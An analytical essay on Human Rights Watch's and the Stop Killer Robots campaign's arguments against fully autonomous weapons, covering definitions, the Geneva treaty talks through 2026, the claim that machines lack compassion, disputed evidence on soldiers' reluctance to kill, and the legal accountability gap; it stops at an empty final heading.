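# Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign on machines that lack compassion

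## The weapons, the three reports and the founding of the campaign

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of nongovernmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Human Rights Watch, a New York-based organisation that investigates abuses and presses governments to end them, helped to found the coalition in 2012 and coordinated it in its early years. It wrote much of the coalition's case with the International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) at Harvard Law School, where supervised students work on human rights problems. Some of the arguments are familiar from other arms control debates, such as that the weapons would hit the wrong people and would spread. Human Rights Watch and IHRC also argue, more unusually, that machines cannot feel the pity that can stop a soldier from killing someone even when the law permits it, so letting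 machines decide would remove a restraint on killing.

### What counts as a fully autonomous weapon

The basic vocabulary comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which divides robotic weapons into three categories according to what the human does:

- A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. The armed drones of 2012 belonged here, since a pilot, often on another continent, decided when to shoot.
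- A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it.
- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires with no human input at all.

The term "fully autonomous weapon" covers every out-of-the-loop weapon and any on-the-loop weapon whose operator supervises it too little to make a practical difference.

That extension is needed because of how people behave when they oversee fast machines. In 2005 the United States deployed C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, at its bases in Iraq. An operator had to certify each target almost instantly, before it landed. Peter W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, said that operators had half a second to override the machine and that few would challenge what they took to be its better judgment. This is automation bias, the tendency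 to trust an automated system even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Drone swarms are also hard to oversee. In an August 2012 test, a single operator commanded a whole swarm with a laptop and a military radio, and many experts doubted that one person could effectively oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft. If the definition depended only on whether a person was present, an army could escape it by seating someone in front of a screen, even if that person could not use their veto in practice.

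Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) excludes a weapon from the category of fully autonomous weapons if a human exercises oversight, effective review and veto power over its specific targets and strikes. By then Human Rights Watch and IHRC had also adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for what fully autonomous weapons lack, meaning the degree of human understanding and decision over a use of force that the campaign wants the law to require. A half-second veto plainly falls short of this, but how much more would be enough is still disputed.

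### Whether such weapons exist

In 2012 Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", and repeated this in 2015 and 2018. Some military and robotics experts expected them within 20 to 30 years of 2012. *Losing Humanity* also lists many existing weapons that it classes as precursors. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a ship's gun that detects incoming missiles and fires at them, in 1980. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to a rocket in a split second and relies on an operator to approve it immediately. Human Rights Watch called such systems automatic rather than autonomous, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey. By his definition, an automatic machine runs through a programmed sequence in a structured setting, while an autonomous one can handle an open, unstructured setting. The existing systems also stay in one place and shoot at munitions,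 which makes them less dangerous to civilians.

Other weapons in the catalogue are harder to classify as under human control. The SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea installed along its border with North Korea in 2010, could detect a person two miles away by day. It needed a human command to fire, although an engineering journal reported that it had an automatic mode. The Israeli Harpy, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, flies to a patrol area, searches for hostile radar signals and destroys the target with an explosive warhead. Human Rights Watch held that humans still controlled the decision to use lethal force in all these systems, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the Harpy.

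Human Rights Watch has since changed its terms. Its topic page, *Killer Robots*, defines an "autonomous weapons system" as any system that selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor processing rather than human input. The page acknowledges that some weapons meeting this wider definition have existed for years, though within limits on their type, area, environment and duration of use. The Phalanx and the Harpy both seem to fit. The early denial and the later acknowledgement do not really contradict each other, because they concern different sets of weapons.

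Evidence about current wars is thinner. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that governments calling for a treaty in November 2026 pointed to AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But "AI-powered" could describe a drone whose software only tracks a target the pilot has picked, as well as one that picks the target itself. Weapons in the wider sense are certainly in service. The label doesn't establish whether any army now fields a weapon that hunts people without meaningful human control, because that depends on what the weapon's operators do.

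### The rules the weapons would have to follow

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, limits whom the parties to an armed conflict may attack and how. No treaty in this body of law deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general rules apply to them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether its use would break those rules.

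Two of these rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to spare civilians. This was never easy, and it has become harder in wars where fighters wear no uniform and soldiers have to judge people by their conduct and apparent intentions. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. Commanders must judge this in advance, on the information available, and courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch and IHRC give the example of an autonomous aircraft that has correctly located an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, a school bus may turn into the street, and the value of killing the leader may change with the course of the war. They doubt that any program could keep up with the changes in the street, and they deny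 that an algorithm could settle how much the leader's death would matter militarily.

### Three reports

Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who worked both in Human Rights Watch's arms division and at IHRC, is the series' principal author. Human Rights Watch's summary sheet, *Reviewing the Record*, lists nine reports from November 2012 to August 2018, on subjects ranging from police use of the weapons to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Three of them contain most of the argument.

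*Losing Humanity* (November 2012, 50 pages) is the broadest of the three reports. Its main claim is that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that provide legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians. Human Rights Watch and IHRC maintain that the weapons could not comply with the legal rules of distinction and proportionality. Their non-legal objections are that the weapons would lack compassion and that leaders would go to war more readily if their own troops ran no risk. A closing chapter discusses who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing. The report has only a short section on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Its summary states that the weapons would "likely" contravene the clause, but the body uses the weaker "might".

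Two days later, the US Department of Defense published its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch (2013) described as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. For up to ten years, the directive generally allowed the department to develop or use fully autonomous systems only if they delivered nonlethal force, though senior officials could waive the restriction.

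*Mind the Gap* (April 2015, 38 pages) deals only with responsibility. Human Rights Watch (2015) released it ahead of a UN meeting in Geneva, claiming that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths. The report uses international criminal law and American civil law to show how each potential defendant would do so. It mentions compassion only in passing, as background, and never mentions the Martens Clause, even in the notes, so its accountability argument does not depend on the clause.

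In August 2018 Human Rights Watch and IHRC published *Heed the Call* (46 pages), which is based entirely on the Martens Clause. Its main claim is that fully autonomous weapons would violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and that states should therefore ban them in advance. *Heed the Call* treats compassion as part of what the law means by humane treatment, whereas the 2012 report treated it as a practical safeguard outside the law.

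### The campaign and its demand

Human Rights Watch and other nongovernmental organisations formed a coalition in 2012 and launched it in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch (2013) named itself the initial coordinator. Several members had been central to the efforts that produced bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and the new campaign likewise sought a treaty completely prohibiting a single class of weapon. At the launch Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, argued for prohibiting the weapons before investment and military doctrine made them impossible to stop. Membership grew to 75 organisations by 2018 and to more than 270 by 2026.

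The initial demand was a "preemptive and comprehensive ban" on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and IHRC considered regulation and rejected it. Some proponents had suggested allowing the weapons only where there were no civilians, or only against targets such as nuclear missile launchers. *Mind the Gap* compares these proposals to earlier arguments for cluster munitions. Defenders of cluster munitions had said that an army could lawfully drop them on an isolated target in the desert, but even generally responsible armies went on to use them widely in populated areas. The report argues that once armies have a weapon, they will not keep to the conditions on its use.

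The coalition now calls for a treaty that would "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons systems. It wants to prohibit systems that operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people, and to regulate the others. This shift from a pre-emptive ban accompanied the wider definition, which includes everything that selects targets by sensor. A ban on all such weapons would cover the Phalanx, which protects ships from missiles and which Human Rights Watch never asked anyone to scrap. The ban also couldn't be pre-emptive, because some of the weapons have been in service for decades. By accepting regulation for some systems, the campaign now partly accepts the kind of rule it once thought armies would break.

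### The talks in Geneva

In the spring of 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, submitted a report to the Human Rights Council. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that he called for national moratoria on the production, transfer, acquisition and use of the weapons, and for an independent panel to study them. That November, 117 states agreed to discuss the weapons the following May under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty whose members had banned blinding lasers in 1995 before any army used them in the field. Three informal meetings followed, and formal talks in a Group of Governmental Experts began in 2017. In *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch and IHRC urged states to finish negotiating a ban by the end of 2019, but negotiations had not begun by then.

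One reason is that the convention works by consensus, so a single objecting state can stop a decision. The experts' 2023 mandate reflects this. It instructed them to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm. Both supporters and opponents of a binding treaty could accept that wording. From 2024 the experts worked under a Dutch chair on a "rolling text", a draft revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, all 128 states reached consensus on a document, as The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*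 (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the progress made, but judged it good enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

That decision fell to the convention's Review Conference, which was scheduled for 16 to 20 November, according to *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026), and ran into the early hours of the 21st. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes the chair, Julien Thöni, announcing that the 128 states would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, but quotes no treaty text. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same result as a failure to agree on a treaty mandate, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Mills also lists the United States and Israel as opponents of a binding treaty. Both descriptions of the result are accurate, because "instrument" can mean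 a binding protocol or a political declaration. The experts themselves are to recommend which it should be, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing". The outcome also misses UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty.

Counts of the states that want binding rules vary, mainly because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the figure at the mid-point of the conference, and press reports put it at about 100. These are positions at one meeting of a convention with 128 parties. The campaign's worldwide tally is 130, so it must include states outside the convention, and it also counts what governments have declared in other forums, such as the UN General Assembly. The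 September 2026 figure of "over 70" is lower because it covers only states willing to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft. The totals also show no clear trend. In July 2018 Human Rights Watch already counted more than 100 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, but only 26 of the states it surveyed then supported the pre-emptive ban that the campaign was asking for.

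## How compassion is said to restrain killing, and the evidence

*Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, makes three claims about how soldiers' emotions affect their conduct in war. In all three, a person holds fire where a robot would shoot. But each claim needs different evidence, and a machine could meet one while failing the others.

One claim is that emotion helps soldiers understand what people intend, and so apply the law correctly. In one example, a frightened mother runs after her two children near a soldier, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns. The soldier can identify with her fear and with the children's game, so he recognises that nobody means him harm. A fully autonomous weapon might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals, and attack. That attack would hit civilians, whom the rule of distinction exists to protect.

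The argument is that compassion can prevent killings that the law permits. Human Rights Watch accepts that a robot might act lawfully if it shot a child who pointed a gun at it. A human soldier in the same position might remember his own children, hold fire, and try to capture the child or advance in a different direction. A machine that followed the laws of war perfectly could still kill the child.

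The remaining claim is that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people. Robots would not identify with their victims and would have to obey, which would make them, in the report's words, "perfect tools of repression".

### Does reading an emotion require having one?

Human Rights Watch adapted the toy-gun case from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who also supplied the reasoning behind it. People can work out what someone intends by consulting their own feelings. For example, a person who has been afraid for a child can recognise that fear in someone else. Guarini and Bello point out that a system without emotions cannot predict people's emotions or actions in this way, because it has no emotional states to start from.

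This is true, but it rules out only one way of recognizing fear. A machine might infer fear from other evidence, such as patterns in how frightened people speak and move, much as a doctor can diagnose an illness she has never had. Human Rights Watch needs the stronger claim that no other way is good enough. It made that claim in 2012, when it denied that technological fixes could give a weapon the ability to relate to humans, and again in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), a reply to twelve arguments against a ban. The 2014 paper lists cues that reveal intention, such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language, and holds that people read them better than machines because they can identify with other people.

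Later evidence counts against the stronger claim. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six AI models five tests that psychologists use to measure how well people understand and manage emotions. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81 per cent correct, compared with 56 per cent for the tests' original human participants, who were mainly students and online workers. Questions that people found easy also tended to be easy for the models, which suggests that both used similar cues in the text.

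Schlegel and colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy, which is accurate reasoning about another person's emotions, from affective empathy, which is feeling with that person. Their results bear only on cognitive empathy, but the toy-gun case requires nothing more, because the soldier can recognise the mother's fear and draw the right conclusion without sharing it. The results are therefore relevant to the case whether or not these models feel anything.

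Combat still differs greatly from a multiple-choice test. The test questions are written descriptions, so someone has already interpreted the scene. A model that reads about a frightened mother shouting at children with toy guns doesn't have to work out that she is afraid or that the guns are toys. A weapon would have to work this out from moving images and noise, perhaps in a language it handles poorly. Schlegel and colleagues warn that real emotional situations are often ambiguous and incomplete, that small changes of wording can disrupt a model's performance, and that the tests come from Western settings. They also cite earlier work in which automatic emotion recognition from video and audio had accuracy comparable to that of humans, even on natural material. But the people in such material are presumably not trying to fool the machine, as insurgents would be. *Losing Humanity* quotes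 the military writer Armin Krishnan on how insurgents might conceal weapons or exploit a robot's limitations.

The report gives a harder case of the same type, in which a robot sentry has shot an intruder once and he is on the ground. He may be badly wounded, slightly wounded, knocked over by the blast, or pretending. If he can no longer fight, a second shot is unlawful. Fellow feeling would not tell a human guard which of these is true, but better sensors might. A machine's lack of feelings therefore no longer seems to bar it from understanding the situation. The remaining doubt is whether it can do so reliably, which tests in realistic conditions could confirm or remove.

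### Arkin's case against emotion

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that emotion can also cause killing, because frightened soldiers shoot people who turn out to be harmless and angry soldiers take revenge. He has drawn on the US Army's 2006 mental health survey of troops in Iraq, in which soldiers reported on their own conduct towards civilians. In his view, a robot would feel neither fear nor anger, and it could wait for a clearer view because it would not need to protect itself. It could also take in and process more information than a soldier, more quickly, and watch how the humans beside it behaved. Evidence that soldiers behave badly doesn't establish that a machine would behave better, so Arkin also has to show how to design one that would.

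His proposal is the "ethical governor", a component that must approve every use of lethal force. Human Rights Watch describes it as two stages, a set of yes-or-no checks followed by a weighing of costs. Broken down further, it works like this:

1. The weapon compares what its sensors report with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may fire. If the attack would violate any constraint, such as the rule of distinction, the weapon may not fire.
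2. If the attack violates nothing, the weapon checks whether its operational orders require it to attack this target. If they don't, it holds fire.
3. The weapon then estimates proportionality. It puts numbers on the chance that the strike will be militarily effective and on the possible damage to civilians and their property, and an algorithm combines statistical data with what the sensors are currently picking up.
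4. It fires only if the attack satisfies every constraint and minimises collateral damage in relation to the military necessity of the target.

The default is not to shoot, since permission is never enough without an order. But the governor is only as reliable as the information it receives. If the sensors classify two children as armed fighters, the attack passes the first check and the governor has no basis for blocking it. Arkin himself lists telling a soldier from a civilian among several "daunting problems" and accepts that it is too early to know whether the scheme can work.

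The governor handles the case about mercy better than Human Rights Watch allows. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, so an army could add a constraint against firing on anyone who appears to be a child. The robot would then spare the child without feeling anything. The example is also an odd choice, because a robot that holds fire risks only equipment, where a soldier would risk his life, so its owners could order it to accept that risk every time. The case is harder if the child is aiming at other people.

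Human Rights Watch's best answer is that nobody can write such rules for every situation in advance. A rule about children, for example, does not cover an old man who has picked up his dead son's rifle. A soldier who feels compassion can respond to a case that no one foresaw, but compassion is much less dependable than a rule because the next soldier may not feel it.

*Losing Humanity* grants that Arkin's observations about fear and anger "have some merit", and Human Rights Watch repeats the phrase in 2014, when it adds pain and hunger to the list of things that cloud soldiers' judgment. It replies that people also feel empathy and are generally reluctant to kill, so a weapon without emotions lacks these restraints as well as fear and anger. Once both sides agree that emotion does some harm and some good, they are arguing about how much it does of each. Human Rights Watch offered evidence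 about how much good emotion does.

### The resistance to killing

The evidence comes from military psychology. *Advancing the Debate* quotes Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger, who wrote in *On Killing* (1995) that there is "within man an intense resistance to killing their fellow man", so strong that many soldiers will die before they overcome it. A footnote adds that S.L.A. Marshall, a journalist who served as a US Army historian in the Second World War, found that usually only 15 to 20 per cent of American troops would fire at the enemy.

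Marshall published this in *Men Against Fire* (1947). His method was to gather the survivors of a fight and question them together until the whole action became clear. *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot*, a 1989 American Heritage article by Frederic Smoler, reports Marshall's claim that on average no more than 15 per cent of the men had fired at all during an engagement, and only about one in four even in the most spirited companies. The only explanation Marshall gave that resembles compassion was that civilised people absorb a fear of aggression that "stays [the] trigger finger". He also blamed fear, which paralyses the body, and the habit in any group of leaving the work to a few.

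Eminent historians, including John Keegan and Max Hastings, repeated the figures, but according to American Heritage their only source was Marshall. Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded an American rifle company in Germany, did not believe them, and one of his old sergeants asked whether Marshall thought they had clubbed the Germans to death. Leinbaugh told Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, about his doubts. Spiller searched the records for the origin of the numbers and published the results in 1988. The number of companies Marshall said he had interviewed kept changing, from about 400 in the book to 603 in his lectures. According to Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, Spiller also calculated from Marshall's own estimate of the time each interview needed that so many would have taken him until well into the postwar years, but Marshall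 did not continue interviewing for that long.

Later evidence cast more doubt on Marshall's figure. For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (2003), Chambers interviewed Frank Brennan, who as a young lieutenant had escorted Marshall to several group interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan admired Marshall's method. He remembered open questions and a few cryptic notes on a steno pad, but who had fired came up only incidentally. When Brennan asked whether the percentages in Marshall's book were supportable, Marshall assured him that they were, but Brennan could not recall a definite answer about whether anyone had tried to quantify them. Marshall's papers contain no statistical analysis, and Chambers concludes that the figure "was probably a guess".

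Engen argues that even if Marshall's figure were right, it would not show a resistance to killing. Marshall mostly met each company once, so he could not know whether the same men failed to fire in every battle or different men each time. Soldiers may also hold fire because they are afraid or exhausted, see no target, or have orders to wait. The Canadian army, which fought the same enemy in the same theatre, taught its infantry to hold fire because early shooting wasted ammunition and gave away positions. Its officers complained in their questionnaires about too much firing and never about too little. British and Canadian weapons specialists studied infantry arms in more than 100 rifle companies between June 1944 and May 1945, and they do not seem to have noticed large numbers of men who would not fight. Engen admits that their silence is weak evidence, and that some American reports independent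 of Marshall contain complaints about men not firing.

Besides Marshall, Human Rights Watch's footnote mentions American Civil War soldiers who repeatedly loaded their rifles without firing, nineteenth-century French troops who fired into the air, and a 1986 British study of 100 battles and test trials. It takes all three examples from Grossman's book, and they leave the same question open as Marshall's evidence does. A man who keeps reloading may be unwilling to kill, or he may be too terrified to know what he is doing. Engen judges the evidence for an inborn resistance to killing to be indirect and usually ambiguous.

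Even if Marshall had been right about everything, training could still weaken the restraint he described. He reported that the share of men firing rose to 55 per cent in Korea after the army changed its training, and Grossman holds that good conditioning can raise it to nearly 100 per cent. A restraint that training can remove would be weakest in well-trained professional armies, the ones *Losing Humanity* expected to field autonomous weapons first. The report acknowledges that armies try to produce something close to a "robot psychology" in their troops, but maintains that soldiers can still identify with civilians, whatever their training.

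That may well be so, but the studies were about shooting at enemies, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges. It considers it "reasonable to assume" that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill bystanders, prisoners and the wounded. I expect most readers would agree that this is true of ordinary soldiers in ordinary circumstances. Arkin disputes that it holds for soldiers who are frightened or vengeful.

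The reports kept the claim even though most of the historians' criticism predates them. In *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch and IHRC again attributed "an innate resistance to killing" to most humans. A later report on autonomous weapons, quoted by Common Dreams, makes the more careful claim that the systems lack "emotions like compassion that can generate restraint to violence". This version requires only that some soldiers sometimes hold fire out of pity, which nobody in the dispute denies, but it doesn't indicate how many do.

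### A hypothetical count

Whether machines would kill fewer people than soldiers depends partly on how many people soldiers spare out of compassion. Suppose, for illustration, that in 1,000 encounters soldiers wrongly kill 30 people and, out of compassion, spare 10 others whom they could lawfully have shot. A machine that wrongly kills *W* people and spares none of those 10 would kill *W* + 10, compared with 30 for the soldiers, leaving aside the lawful killings that both would carry out. The machine would kill fewer people only if *W* were below 20, a cut in wrongful killings of more than a third. A machine that makes somewhat fewer mistakes than soldiers could therefore still kill more people.

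The result depends heavily on how often soldiers show mercy. If they spare only 2 people, the machine does better with fewer than 28 wrongful killings, a much easier standard to meet. If they spare 30 or more, a machine that spares nobody cannot do better than the soldiers, even if it never makes a mistake. Marshall's figures would suggest a very large number if the riflemen who did not fire were showing mercy, but the number could be tiny if many of them were waiting for a target or obeying orders. Rules can also save some of the people soldiers would spare. If a constraint against shooting children saved 4 of the 10, the machine's toll would be *W* + 6 and the threshold would rise to 24.

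An army would object that the count leaves out what happens next, since a fighter who is spared may go on to kill someone. The count also gives an armed fighter's life the same weight as a civilian's, which the laws of war do not. These objections reduce the value of mercy but don't eliminate it. The example exposes a gap in Arkin's position, because a robot that obeyed the law better than soldiers do would not necessarily kill fewer people.

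### Why a shell is different

Artillery shells also lack compassion, and nobody proposes to ban them for that reason. Human Rights Watch could reply that its argument concerns whoever decides to fire. In 2012 it objected to delegating to machines "the decision of when to fire on a target". A person chooses where and when to fire a shell, and could feel pity and refuse. An autonomous weapon may make that choice hours after a person last controlled it.

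Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, legal scholars who oppose a ban, argue that people will still make the necessary judgments when they program and launch the system. In 2014 Human Rights Watch replied that deciding to deploy a weapon is different from deciding to begin, change or break off an attack. This seems right for compassion, because a commander who launches the weapon can worry about civilians in general but can't take pity on a particular child the weapon encounters later.

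The reply limits the argument from compassion, because much human killing already happens at a distance. A gunner who fires at map coordinates never sees the people there. *Losing Humanity* reports that some drone operators compare their strikes to a video game, and quotes an army chaplain's worry about soldiers who see the enemy as "blips on a screen". Human Rights Watch presents this as a warning about where robots will lead. It also implies that less compassion is lost when a machine replaces a distant gunner than when it replaces a sentry at a checkpoint. If compassion is the reason for keeping a human in control, that person must be able to see who is about to die and have time to stop.

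### Troops who refuse

Better technology would do less to weaken the claim about repression. A weapon that could tell a protester from a gunman perfectly would be more useful to a dictator who wanted to shoot protesters. Arkin's governor would not help the protesters, since the dictator's engineers would decide which constraints to install. In 2014 Human Rights Watch widened the claim to cover leaders who order war crimes or attacks on civilians in enemy countries.

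The evidence is thin here too. Both reports assert that hardened troops can eventually turn on such a leader, but neither names a case. Troops who refuse may be moved by pity, but they may also expect the regime to fall and want to be on the winning side. Rulers already reduce the risk of refusal by choosing units that have no ties to the people they will be shooting at. Soldiers can also disobey out of hatred and massacre people their commanders told them to protect. A machine that obeys would neither spare people nor massacre them against orders, so whether its obedience protects civilians depends on who gives the orders.

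A ruler who wants such weapons for use at home also has little reason to join a treaty against them. Human Rights Watch responds by calling for a ban on development and production as well as use, so that the weapons never spread to governments with little regard for the law. To work, the ban would have to stop the states most able to build the weapons, whatever those states intended to do with them.

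## Who answers for an unlawful killing by a machine

Compassion can stop a soldier from killing someone, and if it doesn't, fear of prison still might. If he kills unlawfully anyway, a court can punish him. In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch treats deterrence and retribution as the main purposes of punishment. A conviction acknowledges that someone wronged the victims, and by blaming one person it makes revenge against a whole people less likely. A fully autonomous weapon would feel no pity, fear of prison or remorse, so any deterrent would have to work on the people who build, buy and launch it.

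The Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute war crimes such as wilful attacks on civilians, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that when a machine kills unlawfully, there would often be nobody to charge and nobody the victims could successfully sue.

### Who could stand trial

In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) imagines a land-based autonomous weapon, meant to protect troops, that enters a remote village and kills everyone it encounters. Suppose that its makers and users all wanted it to obey the laws of war, that it passed its tests, and that nobody foresaw the massacre.

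The weapon itself could not stand trial. A crime requires a criminal act and a mental state, usually intent, and the weapon has no intentions. International criminal courts also generally try only human beings. Even if states changed that rule, punishment would be pointless, because a machine cannot suffer or understand why it is being punished. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) adds that altering the software of a "convicted" robot would probably not satisfy victims who wanted retribution.

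The commander or operator who sent the weapon out is a more plausible defendant. Direct responsibility covers people who commit, plan or order a crime. As Human Rights Watch reads international criminal law, people who deploy the weapon are directly responsible only if they intended a crime, such as killing civilians, and nobody in the village case intended one.

A commander can also be liable indirectly. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors commit a crime if they fail to prevent or punish the crimes of their subordinates. *Mind the Gap* treats the weapon as the subordinate and finds a problem with each condition:

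- The subordinate must have committed a crime. A machine without intentions cannot, so strictly speaking the doctrine never applies, and the other problems matter only if a court waives this condition.
- The commander must have known of the crime or had reason to know. This takes information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and carelessly failing to look for such information does not count.
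- The commander must have failed to prevent or punish the crime. Nobody can punish a robot, and it may attack too fast for anyone to stop it, or after losing contact with its operator.
- The commander must have had effective control. Formal authority over the weapon is not enough.

After a robot's first massacre, its commander would have some warning of another. But Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would be a warning about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. A court could reasonably decide that it covers them all, because copies of a program share its faults, while one soldier's crime reveals little about his comrades. Even so, on this analysis, nobody could stand trial for the first massacre, whereas a soldier who had carried it out could be tried even if his commander had suspected nothing.

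Alessandra Spadaro, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, agrees that the doctrine does not fit, because it requires a subordinate who can be punished and a different kind of control than people have over weapons. She still finds it useful for working out how closely a superior must supervise.

Programmers and manufacturers would rarely face criminal liability unless they designed the weapon to commit crimes. They may know even less than the commander about the situations in which it will be used. Human Rights Watch also expects operators and programmers to blame one another. Crootof gives this concern little weight because courts routinely settle such questions of fact.

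### Suing the army or the manufacturer

Victims can sue for damages without proving a crime. Human Rights Watch examines such suits mainly under American law, reasoning that if victims could not win in a country so friendly to plaintiffs, they would be unlikely to win elsewhere.

The US government is immune from civil suits unless it waives its immunity. It has done so for some claims, but not for those that arise in a foreign country, from combat, or from policy decisions, which probably include the choice of a weapon. Military contractors share much of this protection. A manufacturer is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the manufacturer did not hide a danger it knew about. A manufacturer that did hide one would lose this defence, but it could still claim a separate immunity for wartime activities.

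Even without immunity, victims would struggle to prove that the weapon was defective. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design. A court can infer one when a car's brakes fail, but not when a weapon kills civilians, because the laws of war permit some incidental civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as intended. Victims could argue instead that the design itself was unreasonably dangerous. One test relies on what ordinary consumers expect, and US courts have found even cruise control too complicated for it. Another weighs the product's risks against its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer design, but a new kind of weapon may have no comparable alternative. Victims would also need a lawyer in a distant country and experts to examine the software, which the government might declare a state secret.

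Most of these obstacles have little to do with autonomy. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Crootof recounts that the ship's combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, but that the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. The Navy never publicly punished anyone. As Human Rights Watch notes, immunity protected both the government and the weapon's manufacturer from civil claims. People had decided to fire, and the families still got neither a trial nor a judgment. The civil half of *Mind the Gap* is therefore better evidence that the law generally serves war victims badly than that autonomous weapons would create a new gap.

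Under a no-fault scheme, victims would claim compensation from the government that used the weapon, and would have to prove only that it had harmed them, not that it was defective. Existing schemes for vaccine injuries work this way. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to a scheme for weapons, or that the weapons have the social value that justifies such schemes for vaccines. Its main objection is that a payment without a finding of fault condemns nobody, so it would not provide adequate deterrence or retribution. This seems right about retribution but less convincing about deterrence, because a government that had to pay for every wrongful death would have a reason to buy safer weapons, although a rich government might choose to keep paying instead.

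### The decision to deploy

Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013) had already criticised the shorter version of the argument in *Losing Humanity*. Schmitt says the argument rests on a false premise, because the people who program and launch the weapon can still be responsible for what it does. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A commander who ordered the attack, or who learned of it later and did nothing to hold those responsible to account, would also be guilty. Schmitt adds that US policy already requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the laws of war.

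In *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, Charles Dunlap (2016) objects to the complaint in *Mind the Gap* that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees adequate accountability". He argues that nobody can guarantee accountability, but that the law has sufficient tools to impose it when appropriate, and that autonomous weapons are not exempt from the rules that govern other weapons. This is a strong point, since the law does not guarantee a conviction for every civilian death. A soldier who honestly and reasonably mistakes a civilian for a fighter is not a war criminal, so human warfare also produces deaths for which nobody goes to prison. Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that targeting mistakes must always leave gaps in accountability. If she is right, the existence of these gaps in human warfare is a weak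 reason to accept them with machines.

In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch quotes Schmitt's argument and replies that people who deploy the weapon would be directly responsible only if they meant to commit a crime. It also repeats its 2014 distinction between deploying a weapon and deciding to attack. The two sides are to some extent discussing different cases. Schmitt's operator takes a weapon that cannot recognise civilians and uses it in a place full of them, while the weapon in the village had passed its tests. Crootof calls situations like Schmitt's "the easy cases". She calls a massacre that happens although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly "the hard case", and she agrees with Human Rights Watch that nobody is criminally liable for it.

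### How much risk is criminal

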